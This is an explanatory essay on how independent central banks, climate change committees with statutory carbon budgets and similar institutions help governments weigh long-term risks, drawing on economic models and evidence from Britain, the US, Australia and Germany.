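# Independent agencies, advisory commissions and binding plans as ways to lengthen government time horizons

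## Why governments neglect distant risks and what institutions can change

Short-termism in government means giving future costs and benefits less weight in policy than can be justified. It is a danger wherever a government must make sacrifices now for a later benefit, as with repairing bridges, funding pensions, cutting greenhouse gas emissions or preparing for a pandemic. Catastrophic AI risk, the risk that advanced AI causes mass death or that people permanently lose control of it, poses the same problem because precautions require sacrifices today, and the leader who takes them may be long out of office before anyone learns whether they mattered. Several kinds of institution exist to keep governments attending to such concerns when leaders change. Five have a record worth studying: independent central banks, climate change committees, commissioners for future generations, court-enforced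 duties to people not yet born, and China's five-year plans, which the Communist Party backs by scoring its officials against targets.

### When the present may come first

Preferring the present is sometimes justified. The political philosopher González-Ricoy gives two reasons in *Intergenerational Justice and Institutions for the Long Term*. If later generations will be richer, an extra dollar will benefit them less than it benefits us, so it can be fair for them to pay more of the cost. Money spent on a distant benefit could also have earned a return elsewhere. At 5% a year, $100 grows to about $163 in ten years, so a $100 project that yields only $150 by then leaves people in the future worse off than investing the money would have.

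On González-Ricoy's account, the preference becomes wrongful when it wastes resources even after such discounting, or when it breaks a duty to people who come later. As an example of waste, he cites an estimate by Heckman and colleagues that a dollar spent on preschool for disadvantaged African-American children yields $12.20 in long-term social gains, discounted at 5% a year. Philosophers disagree about the duty. González-Ricoy thinks we owe equality to today's children, but owe those not yet born only enough to meet some minimum, such as their basic needs. A catastrophe would breach even that minimum, and the argument from future wealth does not excuse it, since the harm would itself leave later people poor or dead.

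### Motives, knowledge and institutions

John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform*, sort the causes of short-termism into three groups, as González-Ricoy does. Motivational causes come from what people want. Even well-informed voters may be impatient, and politicians want to keep their seats and tend to favour people they know, all of whom are alive now. There are also epistemic causes, which are limits on what people know or notice. A minister who cares about the future may still not know whether a policy will work decades from now, or may respond to vivid dangers and overlook abstract ones. John and MacAskill suggest that some governments responded to the new coronavirus this way, assuming it would behave like the earlier diseases SARS and MERS when they could have forecast from its own rates of spread and fatality.

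Institutions can cause neglect even when officials have good motives and knowledge. A state may be too weak or corrupt to carry out a long programme, or may hold back because other countries would benefit without contributing. Official estimates of a law's cost usually cover only the next few years to a decade. John and MacAskill put the working horizon of elected officials at two to five years. This classification of causes is rough. González-Ricoy counts the wish for re-election as a motive, while John and MacAskill treat electoral incentives as institutional. Either choice is defensible, because the wish for re-election leads officials to neglect distant risks only when elections are held every few years.

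John and MacAskill report a broad consensus that political actors prefer earlier benefits merely because they come earlier, but experiments on voters point mainly to doubt that the government will deliver. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) describes an experiment that asked Americans about a reform to Social Security, the public pension scheme, that would raise taxes and trim benefits modestly now to prevent a funding crisis later. Some respondents read that the crisis was five years away, and others that it was forty. Support was nearly 20 percent higher in the five-year version. But the gap shrank when respondents also read that the reform was simple bookkeeping, and it appeared only among people with little trust in government.

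That result may not hold for every time horizon. *The Conditionality of Political Short‐Termism* (Ogami, 2024), a review of empirical and experimental studies, includes a Finnish experiment in which support fell sharply for benefits 20 to 30 years away, and trust in parliament, parties and politicians made no difference.

### Turnover and broken promises

Leader turnover, the replacement of a head of government or ruling party by election or otherwise, can shorten horizons even when the leader is fairly patient. Take a leader who discounts by 3% a year, so that a benefit one year away counts for 0.97 of the same benefit today, and who has an 80% chance each year of staying in office. Assume that this leader cares only about benefits received in office. A benefit ten years off then has a weight of

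(0.97 × 0.8)^10 ≈ 0.08

against 0.97^10 ≈ 0.74 for a leader certain to stay. The insecure leader will turn down a project unless it returns more than twelve times its cost in ten years; the secure one asks for about 1.4 times. In effect the insecure leader discounts at 22% a year, and impatience accounts for only a small part of that.

The figure of 0.08 depends heavily on the assumption that the leader gives no weight to benefits that arrive after leaving office. If the leader gave them half weight, out of concern for the country or for a reputation, the figure would rise to about 0.41. Expected defeat also does not always push policy in the same direction. Pettersson Lidbom (2000) studied the debts of Swedish local governments and estimated that a right-wing government certain of losing office borrowed 15% more than one certain of staying, whereas a left-wing government borrowed 11% less.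 This pattern fits a theory in which governments use debt strategically. A party that wants low spending can leave debt behind to constrain a successor that wants to spend more. Such a government is planning beyond its own term, but not to benefit future taxpayers.

Even if leaders never changed, governments would still face time inconsistency, where the policy that is best to announce today stops being the one a government wants to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, illustrated this with houses on a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built there, so it declares that it will not pay for dams or levees. People expect that protecting the houses will be the sensible course once they are built, so they build, and the government protects them. The problem is that the government has no way to make tomorrow's policymakers honour the announcement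 for the sake of its effect on decisions today. Kydland and Prescott say explicitly that myopia is not to blame; everyone in the example is rational, and the policymakers take the whole future into account. Their application of the same reasoning to inflation became a leading argument for independent central banks.

A firm rule against flood relief would make the announcement believable, but Buol and Vaughan (2003) point out in *Rules vs. Discretion* that such a rule would also abandon families beside a river that hardly ever floods. They suggest that officials with some independence from politics and a reputation for keeping their word might be able to help these families without encouraging others to build in the wrong place. A government can therefore make a promise believable either by writing a rule or by handing the decision to someone with less reason to break the promise.

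### How far democracies differ

Elections by themselves do not explain why governments are short-sighted, because democracies differ widely in how short-sighted they are. González-Ricoy notes that they vary greatly in how much public debt they amass, how much they invest in education and how well they preserve their forests. The approach of an election also has no uniform effect in the studies that Ogami reviews. Fankhauser and colleagues found that democracies pass significantly fewer climate laws in election years, though more on average than non-democracies. However, McAlexander and Urpelainen found that members of the US House of Representatives in both parties were more likely to support environmental measures before an election, and Sheffer and colleagues found no sign that an upcoming election discouraged Canadian local politicians from investing in infrastructure.

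The security of those in power seems to matter more. Jacobs traced costly pension reforms in Canada, Germany, Britain and the United States partly to governments that could lose some votes and stay in office. Finnegan (2019) argues in *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* that proportional electoral rules also help, because they make politicians safer and so more willing to impose short-term costs. A study by Cronert and colleagues found that Swedish local politicians who saw little risk of a later reversal were also less likely to think that long-term investment would lose them votes. These findings match what we would expect from the turnover arithmetic. Much of the evidence comes from case studies and correlations in rich countries, with a heavy focus on climate policy, and it does not rule out that countries with secure governments differ in some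 other way that explains the result.

### Insulating and constraining devices

Proportional electoral rules have other purposes, and any help they give to the future is a by-product. González-Ricoy concentrates on institutions meant mainly to serve the long term, which have dominated recent debate, and especially on two types. An insulating device moves a decision, or the monitoring of it, away from elected or ruling politicians. It can be an agency, which has final authority to decide, or a watchdog, which can advise, monitor and report but cannot decide policy. A constraining device leaves politicians in charge but makes it harder for them to depart from a long-term goal. Examples include constitutional clauses that courts enforce and trust funds, which are accounts that the law reserves for a single purpose.

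An independent central bank is an agency. Climate change committees and future-generations commissioners are watchdogs. The commissioners are public officials who represent people who are not yet born or cannot yet vote. Some have had more than advisory powers; Israel's could delay legislation. The United Kingdom combines its climate committee with a constraining device, the carbon budget, which legally caps the country's total greenhouse gas emissions over five years. Court-enforced duties to future generations are also constraining devices, although the judges who apply them are themselves insulated, and González-Ricoy lists constitutional courts among the agencies.

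China's plans fit the scheme less well, because González-Ricoy had elected officials in mind. A binding target, which the government itself must meet, constrains the officials responsible for it, and failure counts against them in cadre evaluation, the Party's scoring of officials against assigned targets. The top leadership is not constrained in the same way, because it can change the targets.

Insulated officials can respond to new information, but freedom from voters does not make them care about the future. González-Ricoy cites research suggesting that central bankers and judges are no less partisan in their goals than ordinary citizens. Rules are more predictable than officials but work badly when circumstances change unexpectedly, and politicians who want to avoid a rule can use a loophole that was added for flexibility.

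Neither type can bind a government absolutely. In *Ulysses goes to Washington*, Reeves (2015) ranks institutions with decision-making power as the strongest kind of commitment, followed by public goals and then formal advice, but adds that a government able to make laws can undo any of these commitments. It is deterred only by the consequences of doing so, which are often political.

### Which devices reassure voters

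Part of that drawback depends on whether the public would mind. Jacobs and Matthews (2015), in *Why citizens don’t like paying for public goods*, summarised three online experiments, published in full in 2017, with representative samples of voting-age Americans. In one, all participants considered raising the petrol tax by a few cents a gallon to repair roads and bridges, but the researchers randomly varied which body would manage the work. Support was one-third higher when local government or the Army Corps of Engineers, the military's public works arm, would manage it than when Congress would. Among conservatives, naming local government instead of Congress doubled support.

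The other two experiments tested rules. Placing the revenue in a trust fund made people more willing to pay, for purposes ranging from environmental protection to border control. Giving budget decisions to unelected, non-partisan officials did little to reassure them. González-Ricoy reports that insulating devices had no observable effect on support for long-term investment.

The explanation is again that citizens doubt the promised benefits will be delivered. A trust fund has a stated purpose, so a diversion of money is easy to spot. Insulated officials are free to choose, and voters cannot punish them for choosing badly. Citizens would also find it hard to work out what a set of unfamiliar officials want. The popularity of the Army Corps complicates this explanation a little, since its engineers are unelected too. Perhaps a known body with a record of building things can earn more trust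 than unnamed experts. The experiments measured opinions of American spending proposals, and an institution with little popular appeal may still last if markets, courts or organised groups defend it.

### Survival and effect

Two tests matter for any of these devices. Does it survive a hostile successor, and does it change decisions while it survives?

Long-term policies must run through many changes of government, so the devices that support them need to last. González-Ricoy argues that a device with poor prospects of lasting can be worse than none, since people may invest in plans that the next government drops. Insulating devices are vulnerable because ordinary statutes usually create them, so a simple majority can end them, and because the future people they serve cannot vote or protest to defend them.

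An agency, commission or plan can also last for decades without changing government decisions. According to Reeves, though, a US commission set up in 1988 to choose military bases for closure did change them. Its recommendations took effect unless Congress rejected the whole list within 45 days, so legislators could no longer save a base by doing nothing.

The tests of survival and effect can conflict, because a new leader has more reason to abolish a body that blocks what the leader wants than one with no power. Effect is also harder to establish than survival. A country that creates a climate committee may already have voters who want lower emissions, in which case some of the cuts would have come anyway. Measuring the effect requires a comparison with what the same government would have decided without the institution, which nobody can observe directly.

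## Independent central banks and the case for delegation

Of all the insulating devices, central banks come closest to allowing that comparison, because many countries made theirs independent at different times and have inflation figures from before and after. A central bank issues a country's money and sets its short-term interest rate, and it is independent when it can do so without politicians' approval. IESE, a Spanish business school, counts only a handful of banks with significant autonomy before 1980, including the German Bundesbank and the US Federal Reserve (the Fed). Many countries then changed their laws. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), reformers in New Zealand, Sweden and the United Kingdom drew extensively on research that began when Kydland and Prescott applied the logic of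 the flood plain to inflation.

### Why a well-meaning government produces too much inflation

Employers and workers usually fix wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, real wages fall, so firms hire more people and output goes up. A government has reason to want this because income taxes and unemployment benefits discourage work, which tends to keep employment below the level that would be best for society, as Barro and Gordon (1981) point out in *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model*. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt. The US public debt was about $1 trillion in 1981, and Barro and Gordon (1983) calculated in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy* that each 1% of surprise inflation would cut its real value by about $10 billion.

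In a simple version of the model, the government chooses inflation to minimise

½π² + ½λ(π − πᵉ − k)²

where π is inflation in per cent, πᵉ the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, k the gain in output the government wants, and λ the weight it puts on output relative to inflation. The first term is the harm that inflation does, and the second is the harm of output falling short of the government's wish. Each point of surprise inflation adds 1% to output.

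Take λ = 0.5 and k = 4, and suppose the government has promised zero inflation and everyone believes it. The wage contracts are already signed, so the government treats πᵉ as fixed. Its best choice is then

π = λ(πᵉ + k) / (1 + λ) = (0.5 × 4) / 1.5 ≈ 1.3%

and it breaks the promise. But workers can do the same sum. If they expect 1.3%, the government prefers about 1.8%, and if they expect 1.8% it prefers slightly more again. Expectations stop climbing only at the rate where the government would choose exactly what people expect. Setting πᵉ equal to π in the formula gives

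π = λk = 0.5 × 4 = 2%

At that point nobody is surprised by the inflation, so the country has 2% excess inflation every year and output no higher than it would have been with zero inflation. The loss on the government's own measure is 6, but it would have been 4 if the government could have bound itself to zero inflation.

The size of this bias depends on who governs. Under a new leader with λ = 1, inflation would be 4%, and Kydland and Prescott note that a change of administration can shift people's expectations immediately.

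A government might still keep its promise so that people trust its next one. Suppose that if the government in the example cheats, people distrust it for one year and expect 2% inflation. Cheating cuts this year's loss by 1.33 and raises next year's by 2, so a government gains from it only if it gives next year less than two-thirds the weight of this one. The insecure leader in the earlier turnover example, with an 80% chance of staying in office, gives next year a weight of 0.78 and so keeps the promise. If the chance of staying falls to 60%, the weight falls to 0.58 and the leader breaks it. Barro and Gordon, who worked out this mechanism with a slightly different measure of loss, found that reputation could support only a compromise between zero inflation and the full bias, and that the compromise got worse as the policymaker's discount rate rose. An impatient or insecure leader will therefore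 find it harder to escape the inflation problem.

### Rogoff's conservative banker

Kydland and Prescott took this as an argument for rules. The case for delegation owes more to Rogoff's *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), which proposed appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than society does. If the banker's λ is 0.125, the formula gives inflation of 0.125 × 4 = 0.5%. Average output does not fall, because the extra inflation had not raised it. An election does not change λ while the banker stays in post.

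The drawback is that a conservative banker does less to protect output when something unexpected hits the economy. Suppose oil prices jump after workers and firms have agreed wages, and output would fall by 3% if inflation stayed at the expected rate. A policymaker with λ = 0.5 lets inflation rise by one point, and output falls by 2%. The conservative banker lets it rise by only a third of a point, and output falls by almost 2.7%. This is why Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. With the numbers used here, the conservative banker is the better choice for society unless shocks have a standard deviation above about 7% of output, which would be extraordinary in a rich country. The threshold is this high in large part because the example assumes that the government wants as much as 4% extra output.

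Later theorists tried to avoid the drawback altogether. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, describe Lohmann's proposal to let the government overrule the bank at some cost to itself. In Lohmann's model the government never does so, because the threat alone makes the bank respond more vigorously to large shocks. Svensson, in *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, would instead give a banker with ordinary preferences a target below the ideal rate by exactly the size of the bias. In the example, the target would be −2%, actual inflation would be zero, and the bank would respond to shocks as strongly as society wants. But a bank that missed its announced target by two points every year would probably lose the public's confidence.

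### What makes a bank independent

In practice, central banks combine delegation with parts of a rule. Debelle and Fischer distinguish goal independence, the freedom to decide what monetary policy is for, from instrument independence, the freedom to decide how to achieve it. New Zealand gave its central bank only instrument independence, through a contract in which the government specified the goals precisely. Similarly, in Britain the Treasury sets a 2% inflation target and the Bank of England adjusts its interest rate to meet it. If inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the target, the governor must explain why in an open letter.

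Other provisions make it harder for a leader to put pressure on the bank. Fed governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a president would ordinarily fill only two of the seven seats in four years, though early resignations often allow more. European Union treaties forbid the European Central Bank from taking instructions from governments or lending to them directly. Central banks also earn their own income, mainly interest on the bonds they hold, so a hostile parliament cannot pressure them by withholding funds. In return, they publish minutes and forecasts so outsiders can check their reasoning against what happens.

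Researchers score such provisions to compare countries. The Congressional Research Service's 2007 review, *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, describes an index by Grilli, Masciandaro and Tabellini that includes eight yes-or-no questions about political independence, such as whether the governor's term is longer than five years and whether the government must approve monetary policy. The Fed scored five on these questions, and the German and Dutch banks scored six. The review warns that law and practice can differ. For example, the Fed loses points on another index because of legal powers that politicians were, in the review's judgement, unlikely ever to use.

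### Lower inflation, and the dispute over why

In *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, Alesina and Summers (1993) compared 16 OECD countries. Where politicians controlled the central bank, inflation tended to be higher and more variable. Political control made little difference to growth, unemployment or real interest rates. The main indices rank the German and Swiss central banks among the most independent. According to the Congressional Research Service, prices rose by an average of 4.9% a year in Germany and 5.0% in Switzerland during the 1970s, against 12.6% in the United Kingdom and 12.5% in Italy.

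Economists began to call independence a free lunch, but Debelle and Fischer doubted it because they found that countries with more independent banks had lost more output in recessions. In the early 1980s the United States lost about 1.8% of a year's output for each percentage point it cut from inflation, while Germany lost about 3.6%. A bank that everyone trusts should be able to reduce inflation with little lost output, since wage demands ought to fall as soon as it announces its intention. Debelle and Fischer concluded that investors believed the Bundesbank but that wage bargainers needed repeated proof of its toughness.

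A deeper objection is that legal independence may not be what lowers inflation. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, argued that differences in how effectively countries' financial sectors oppose inflation explain both which central banks were independent between 1950 and 1989 and which countries had low inflation. If so, a government that copies the Bundesbank's statute without the political support behind it may get no lasting benefit. The timing of disinflation gives this some plausibility, since US inflation fell from an average of 7.1% in the 1970s to 3.0% in the 1990s although Congress had granted the Fed no new independence. Other alternative explanations have done less well. Debelle and Fischer report a test in which measures of organised labour's power and the government's political leaning did not help to explain inflation after controlling for independence.

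Studies of reforms offer a better test than comparisons between countries, because they can compare a country's record before and after a change in the law. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque, in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline*, examined 155 countries from 1972 to 2023 and found that greater legal independence made monetary policy more disciplined and more credible. Large reforms took ten years to have their full effect, and reforms had more effect in countries that had not reversed earlier ones. The gain in credibility may be modest. Cyprus Mail's *ECB warns central bank independence key to price stability* (2026) reports an analysis on the European Central Bank's blog, which found that a reform of average size raised credibility, measured by how closely inflation kept to target, by 6% after ten years. The analysts consider the effect causal. However, governments choose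 when to reform, and one that has just decided to fight inflation is likely to change both the law and its own behaviour, so these methods only partly answer Posen's objection.

The studies also disagree about where reform works. Jung and colleagues find the strongest effects in democracies. In *When Does Policy Reform Work*, Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) found the largest effects in countries whose institutions placed moderate limits on those in power. Reform had less to correct in countries with strong limits, and rulers could ignore the new law if limits were weak. In many developing countries, the laws governing central banks are a poor guide to inflation. Debelle and Fischer cite work by Cukierman and colleagues that found turnover among central bank governors to be a better guide. Countries that frequently replaced their governors had higher inflation and slower growth.

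Researchers also disagree about which provisions matter. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the power to refuse to finance government deficits explains the results in rich countries, and that isolating the bank's board from politics has a negligible effect. It also reports a close link between low inflation and a legal duty to put price stability first. Posen, in *When central banks buy bonds*, a speech given while he was helping to set British interest rates, agreed that the power to refuse matters and attributed it to support from society. But he said that differences in mandate did not predict inflation. The Swiss and American banks had several goals and still kept inflation low.

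Legal independence has kept spreading. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, scored the central bank laws of 155 countries from 1923 to 2023. The study counted 370 reforms and found that reform kept its momentum after the 2008 financial crisis and through the renewed political scrutiny that followed the pandemic. Garriga (2025), in *Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World*, covers 192 countries since 1970 and scores rules on personnel, objectives, policy-making and lending to the government. Both datasets measure only legal provisions, so they miss informal pressure such as a leader's phone call to the governor.

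### When a president leans on the bank

Drechsel (2026), in *Political Pressure on the Fed*, looked for that trace in the daily schedules of US presidents from 1933 to 2016. The schedules record more than 800 contacts with Fed officials, including 160 under Richard Nixon and six under Bill Clinton. Most contacts may not involve pressure, since a president may want advice in a recession. Drechsel therefore based the analysis on late 1971, when Nixon wanted lower interest rates before the 1972 election and reportedly got them from the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns. Nixon and Burns had 17 contacts in each of the last two quarters of 1971.

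The study uses a statistical model of how contacts, interest rates, prices and output affect one another over time. It defines political pressure as an event that increases contacts, lowers interest rates and slightly raises prices, and it requires such an event to be the main reason for the jump in contacts in late 1971. Ten extra contacts in a quarter went with an immediate one-percentage-point cut in interest rates and with prices 4% higher after several years. Pressure half as strong as Nixon's, sustained for six months, would raise prices by about 7% over a decade. Drechsel found little sign that output or employment rose, which is what we would expect from the formula λk.

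The method assumes an initial rise in prices, so the findings are how large and lasting that rise became and how little the economy gained in return. The results also rely heavily on one friendship, between Nixon and Burns, although they were similar when Drechsel added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the Fed in the 1960s. Burns had the legal power to refuse Nixon throughout. That power matters again now because, according to Brookings' *Challenges to independence*, President Trump's efforts to control the Fed, which include an attempt to dismiss one of its governors, are unusual in scale and intensity.

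### Unelected power over who gains

Some critics accept that independence lowers inflation but object to who holds the power. After the 2008 crisis, central bank officials, whom voters could not remove, bought huge quantities of government bonds to push down long-term interest rates. Wachtel and Blejer (2020) argue that this may have helped weak economies, but did so by making rich owners of financial assets richer, while poorer savers with bank deposits earned almost nothing. Buiter (2014), in *Central banks*, sees the danger in the wider role that the crisis gave these institutions. Buiter would let central banks lend to banks that are short of cash, but would leave the rescue of insolvent banks to the treasury and keep central banks largely out of financial regulation.

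Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, replied to this kind of objection in *Unelected Power* (2018). Tucker holds that a democracy may legitimately hand a decision to an agency insulated from day-to-day politics, but only if several conditions hold:

- Legislators can state the goal clearly enough to monitor progress towards it.
- Society's preferences about the goal are reasonably settled.
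- Elected politicians would have trouble keeping a promise to pursue it.
- There is good reason to expect the agency's tools to work.
- The agency does not have to make major choices about distribution or about society's values.

Tucker also wants the law to set the limits of the agency's powers and specify in advance who decides in an emergency. He wants the agency to publish the principles that guide its discretion.

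Every change in interest rates moves money between borrowers and savers, so the condition about distribution cannot require that the agency's decisions have no effect on who gains. The condition is easier to meet if it forbids the agency from choosing who gains and leaves elected governments to correct side effects through taxes and benefits. Ordinary interest-rate policy meets this version fairly well. Years of bond-buying make it harder to meet, because the side effects become large and a government may be unable or unwilling to correct them.

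### Why monetary policy suited delegation

Monetary policy has advantages that few other fields share. Most people dislike inflation whichever party they support, and a statistical office publishes a figure for it every month. A legislature can therefore write the goal down as a number and check whether the central bank is meeting it. Anyone who wants to model an AI regulator on a central bank first has to find a goal that is as widely shared and as easy to measure.

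The results of monetary policy also appear quickly. A change in interest rates has much of its effect on inflation within about two years, so a governor usually serves long enough to answer for the outcome, and the bank can correct its mistakes. This helps to explain why delegation succeeded, but it also makes that success limited evidence that delegation would work for distant harms. Independent banks have looked a few years past the next election, and people have been able to judge their decisions without waiting fifty years.

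A central bank can raise its interest rate, its main tool, in an afternoon without a vote in parliament, a budget or a ministry to carry out the decision. But it still depends on the government's finances. In Debelle and Fischer's model, a government that can force the bank to pay for its deficits also controls inflation, and holding the bank to a fixed inflation path can do society considerable harm if the government spends irresponsibly.

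Finally, interference can hurt the leader who attempts it. Investors who expect higher inflation demand higher interest on government bonds, and the government may have to pay it while that leader is still in office. Banks, pension funds and other bondholders have money at stake in the institution's survival and can lobby for it, much as Posen's account of the financial sector implies. The penalty can come late, though. Drechsel found that political pressure moved inflation expectations much more than an ordinary interest rate cut did, but only after a relatively long delay. Nixon had won his election by a landslide before most of the inflation arrived.

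## Climate change committees and statutory carbon budgets

A government that cuts greenhouse gas emissions will see little effect on the climate before it leaves office, so a climate body cannot earn trust through quick results as a central bank can. Legislatures have also been reluctant to give up control of a policy that affects home heating, cars and farming. David Cameron, as leader of the opposition, wanted "independent experts" to set Britain's emissions targets, but according to Carbon Brief the job stayed with the government. The Climate Change Act 2008 created the Climate Change Committee as a watchdog and bound ministers to five-year caps on national emissions, called carbon budgets.

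### How the seventh carbon budget became law

The Act sets a target for 2050, which Parliament first put at 80% below 1990 levels. In 2019 a Conservative government raised it to 100%, or net zero, which means the country must remove as much greenhouse gas from the air as it still emits. Carbon budgets cap emissions on the way to the target, and the government must set each one about twelve years before it begins. The seventh covers 2038 to 2042 and had to be set by 30 June 2026. Since a British parliament lasts at most five years, voters will have at least two chances to change the government before this cap takes effect and a third before it expires.

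The process starts with the committee recommending a cap. Its members specialise in subjects such as engineering, climate science and economics, and the Act requires them to consider the economy and the public finances along with the science. In 2025 they recommended a cap of 535 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (Mt), an average of 107 Mt a year. This unit counts other greenhouse gases by their warming effect. The country emitted 407 Mt in 2025, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026).

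Ministers then choose the figure. They may depart from the advice if they explain why, but Evans (2026) reports in *Q&A* that no government has ever done so when setting a budget. In June 2026 the energy secretary followed the advice and proposed 535 Mt, a cut of about 87% from 1990 levels (Miliband 2026). The government had also considered cuts of 83% and 89% by 2040, but thought the lower figure would risk too little investment and the higher one might prove undeliverable and damage the country's credibility.

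Both houses of Parliament must approve the order. In 2021 the Commons left the detailed debate on the sixth budget to a small committee of MPs. Beyond the Vote (2026) reports that this time the government accepted a recommendation from the Environmental Audit Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, not to do so. The Commons approved the order on 24 June by 329 votes to 93, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026* (2026).

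The government does not have to explain how it will meet the cap until after the vote, when it must publish a plan "as soon as reasonably practicable". The government estimates that the plan it published in October 2025 for the three earlier budgets would already bring emissions to 84% below 1990 levels by 2040.

Every June the committee reports to Parliament on progress, and the government must by law respond publicly by 15 October. In its 2026 report, the committee criticised a government that broadly shared its aims. It found that the October plan would cut emissions from road transport and buildings more slowly than the previous Conservative government's plan. Growth in heat pump installations in existing homes had dropped from 56% in 2024 to 7% in 2025. Britain has also pledged internationally to cut emissions by 68% by 2030, but the committee judged that plans for only about three-fifths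 of the necessary reductions were credible or carried just some risks.

These yearly reports matter because the formal assessment of a budget comes so late. The government need not publish its final count for the seventh budget until May 2044, eighteen years after the vote. Keir Starmer, the prime minister who oversaw that vote, left office within weeks, and Andy Burnham inherited the cap. Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2026) previewed Burnham's first appearance in the Commons as prime minister at the start of September. The Environmental Audit Committee was due to question the climate committee's chief executive on 9 September. Its notice for the session, *Progress on climate change mitigation* (2026), listed her messages to the new prime minister among the likely topics.

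### When emissions exceed a budget

If the country overshot the seventh budget by 30 Mt, ministers could buy international credits, which pay for emission cuts abroad, up to a limit that Parliament approves. After taking the committee's advice, they could also borrow up to 1% of the eighth budget. If the eighth budget were as large as the seventh, 1% would be 5.35 Mt, less than three weeks' emissions at the permitted rate. The government would then have to tell Parliament how it planned to make up the remaining excess in later years.

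The Act imposes no fines, and the main consequence for a government that misses a budget is embarrassment. Campaigners can also challenge the government's plans in court, and have won twice.

A government that expects to miss a budget might prefer to loosen it. The Act allows this only if circumstances have changed significantly since Parliament approved the figure, and ministers must consult the committee first. The fourth budget is one of the clearer cases in which the Act held back ministers who wanted to do less. In 2011 the Treasury, under George Osborne, resisted the proposed budget, and the coalition government adopted it on condition of a review in 2014. The committee advised that nothing had changed enough to justify a looser cap, and the government left the budget unchanged.

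### Emissions against each budget

No government has yet missed a budget. The first five caps leave out international flights and shipping, which the sixth and seventh include.

| Budget | Years | Cap (Mt) | Yearly average (Mt) | Result or outlook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008–12 | 3,018 | 604 | Met, about 1% under the cap |
| Second | 2013–17 | 2,782 | 556 | Met, about 14% under |
| Third | 2018–22 | 2,544 | 509 | Met, about 15% under |
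| Fourth | 2023–27 | 1,950 | 390 | Well on track |
| Fifth | 2028–32 | 1,725 | 345 | Credible policies in place |
| Sixth | 2033–37 | 965 | 193 | About three-fifths of cuts have credible or fairly credible plans |
| Seventh | 2038–42 | 535 | 107 | Plan due after the June 2026 vote |

Staying under a cap is weak evidence that the cap had any effect. The committee attributed the large surplus in the second period mainly to the effects of the recession and to changes in how Britain counted its share of the European carbon market. Parliament also set the first five budgets when the 2050 target was an 80% cut in emissions, so they were looser than a path to net zero requires.

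The decline of coal power makes it even harder to know what the Act achieved. Electricity supply accounts for almost half of the fall in emissions since 2008, and emissions from coal power reached zero in 2025. European air-pollution rules were already forcing old coal plants to close, and renewable energy was getting cheaper everywhere.

Leroutier (2022), in *Carbon pricing and power sector decarbonization*, estimated what British power sector emissions would have been without the tax on carbon from power stations that began in 2013. The estimate used a weighted mix of other European countries chosen to resemble the British power sector before the tax. Between 2013 and 2017, actual emissions were on average 20% to 26% lower each year than this estimate, and Leroutier attributed at least 80% of the difference to the tax. Parliament passed the tax in a separate finance law. Ministers may have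 wanted it partly to meet the carbon budgets, but it also raised revenue, so the Treasury might have introduced it anyway.

### What politicians do with the advice

For *The impact of strategic climate legislation* (2021), Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan interviewed 33 experts who had worked with the Act. The experts credited it with improving political debate and helping to change the power sector, but saw much less effect in other parts of the economy. In *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (2021), the same researchers found that politicians of different parties in Parliament treated the committee as a trusted source of information and often cited it when arguing for more ambitious policy.

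Shared facts are useful when parties disagree about nearly everything else. But an MP who quotes the committee may already have held the same opinion, and people who have worked with a law for years may be inclined to think it matters. Neither study can establish how much the law has reduced emissions.

The committee seems to have had more influence over the size of the caps than over the policies for meeting them, and a leader can accept a cap for 2042 while putting off the unpopular steps towards it. For the seventh budget the committee proposed changes in diet and limits on the growth of flying, but ministers gave these much less emphasis and so will depend more on expensive technology for removing carbon dioxide from the air. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reports that, around the time of the vote, Starmer announced a cut to the energy department's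 capital spending to pay for defence. In November 2026 the committee was warning Burnham's government against weakening the rule that requires carmakers to sell a rising share of electric vehicles, according to the Climate Change Committee's *Carbon budgets, targets and progress*.

### Support that the Act does not create

Lockwood (2013), in *The political sustainability of climate policy*, argued that the Act relied on political support that it did little to create. Lockwood drew on American research into why some reforms last while later governments undo others. A reform tends to survive if it creates groups that benefit from it and will fight for it, or if people make investments that would lose value if it ended. For example, anyone who tries to cut public pensions faces opposition from millions of pensioners.

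A carbon budget does not pay anyone directly, although policies adopted to meet it can build up an industry, such as offshore wind. Those companies care most about their own contracts, which they might keep even if the Act were repealed. Bondholders lose money when a leader undermines an independent central bank, whereas the main beneficiaries of a carbon budget are spread across the world, and many are not yet born. If Lockwood is right, the Act is safe only while the main parties agree on climate policy.

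### Climate councils in other countries

In Australia, a statute saved a climate advisory body from abolition but did not make the government heed its advice. Tony Abbott, who had campaigned against carbon pricing, became prime minister in September 2013 and within days closed the Climate Commission, which an earlier government had set up without legislation to inform the public. The Climate Change Authority, which advised on targets, was established by statute, and Abbott could not get a repeal through the Senate. The Authority lost most of its staff and much of its influence, but it still existed when a Labor government took office in 2022 and gave it a larger role. The minister must now seek its advice before setting a new emissions target and give reasons for rejecting that advice.

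Germany's 2019 climate law put more pressure on individual ministers by capping each economic sector's annual emissions. A council of five experts checked the figures, and a ministry whose sector exceeded its cap had three months to propose an emergency programme. In 2022 the council judged the transport ministry's programme plainly inadequate. Two years later the governing coalition amended the law. It kept the council, but ministers no longer had to answer for individual sectors, and the government now has to act only when projections for total emissions show an overshoot two years in a row.

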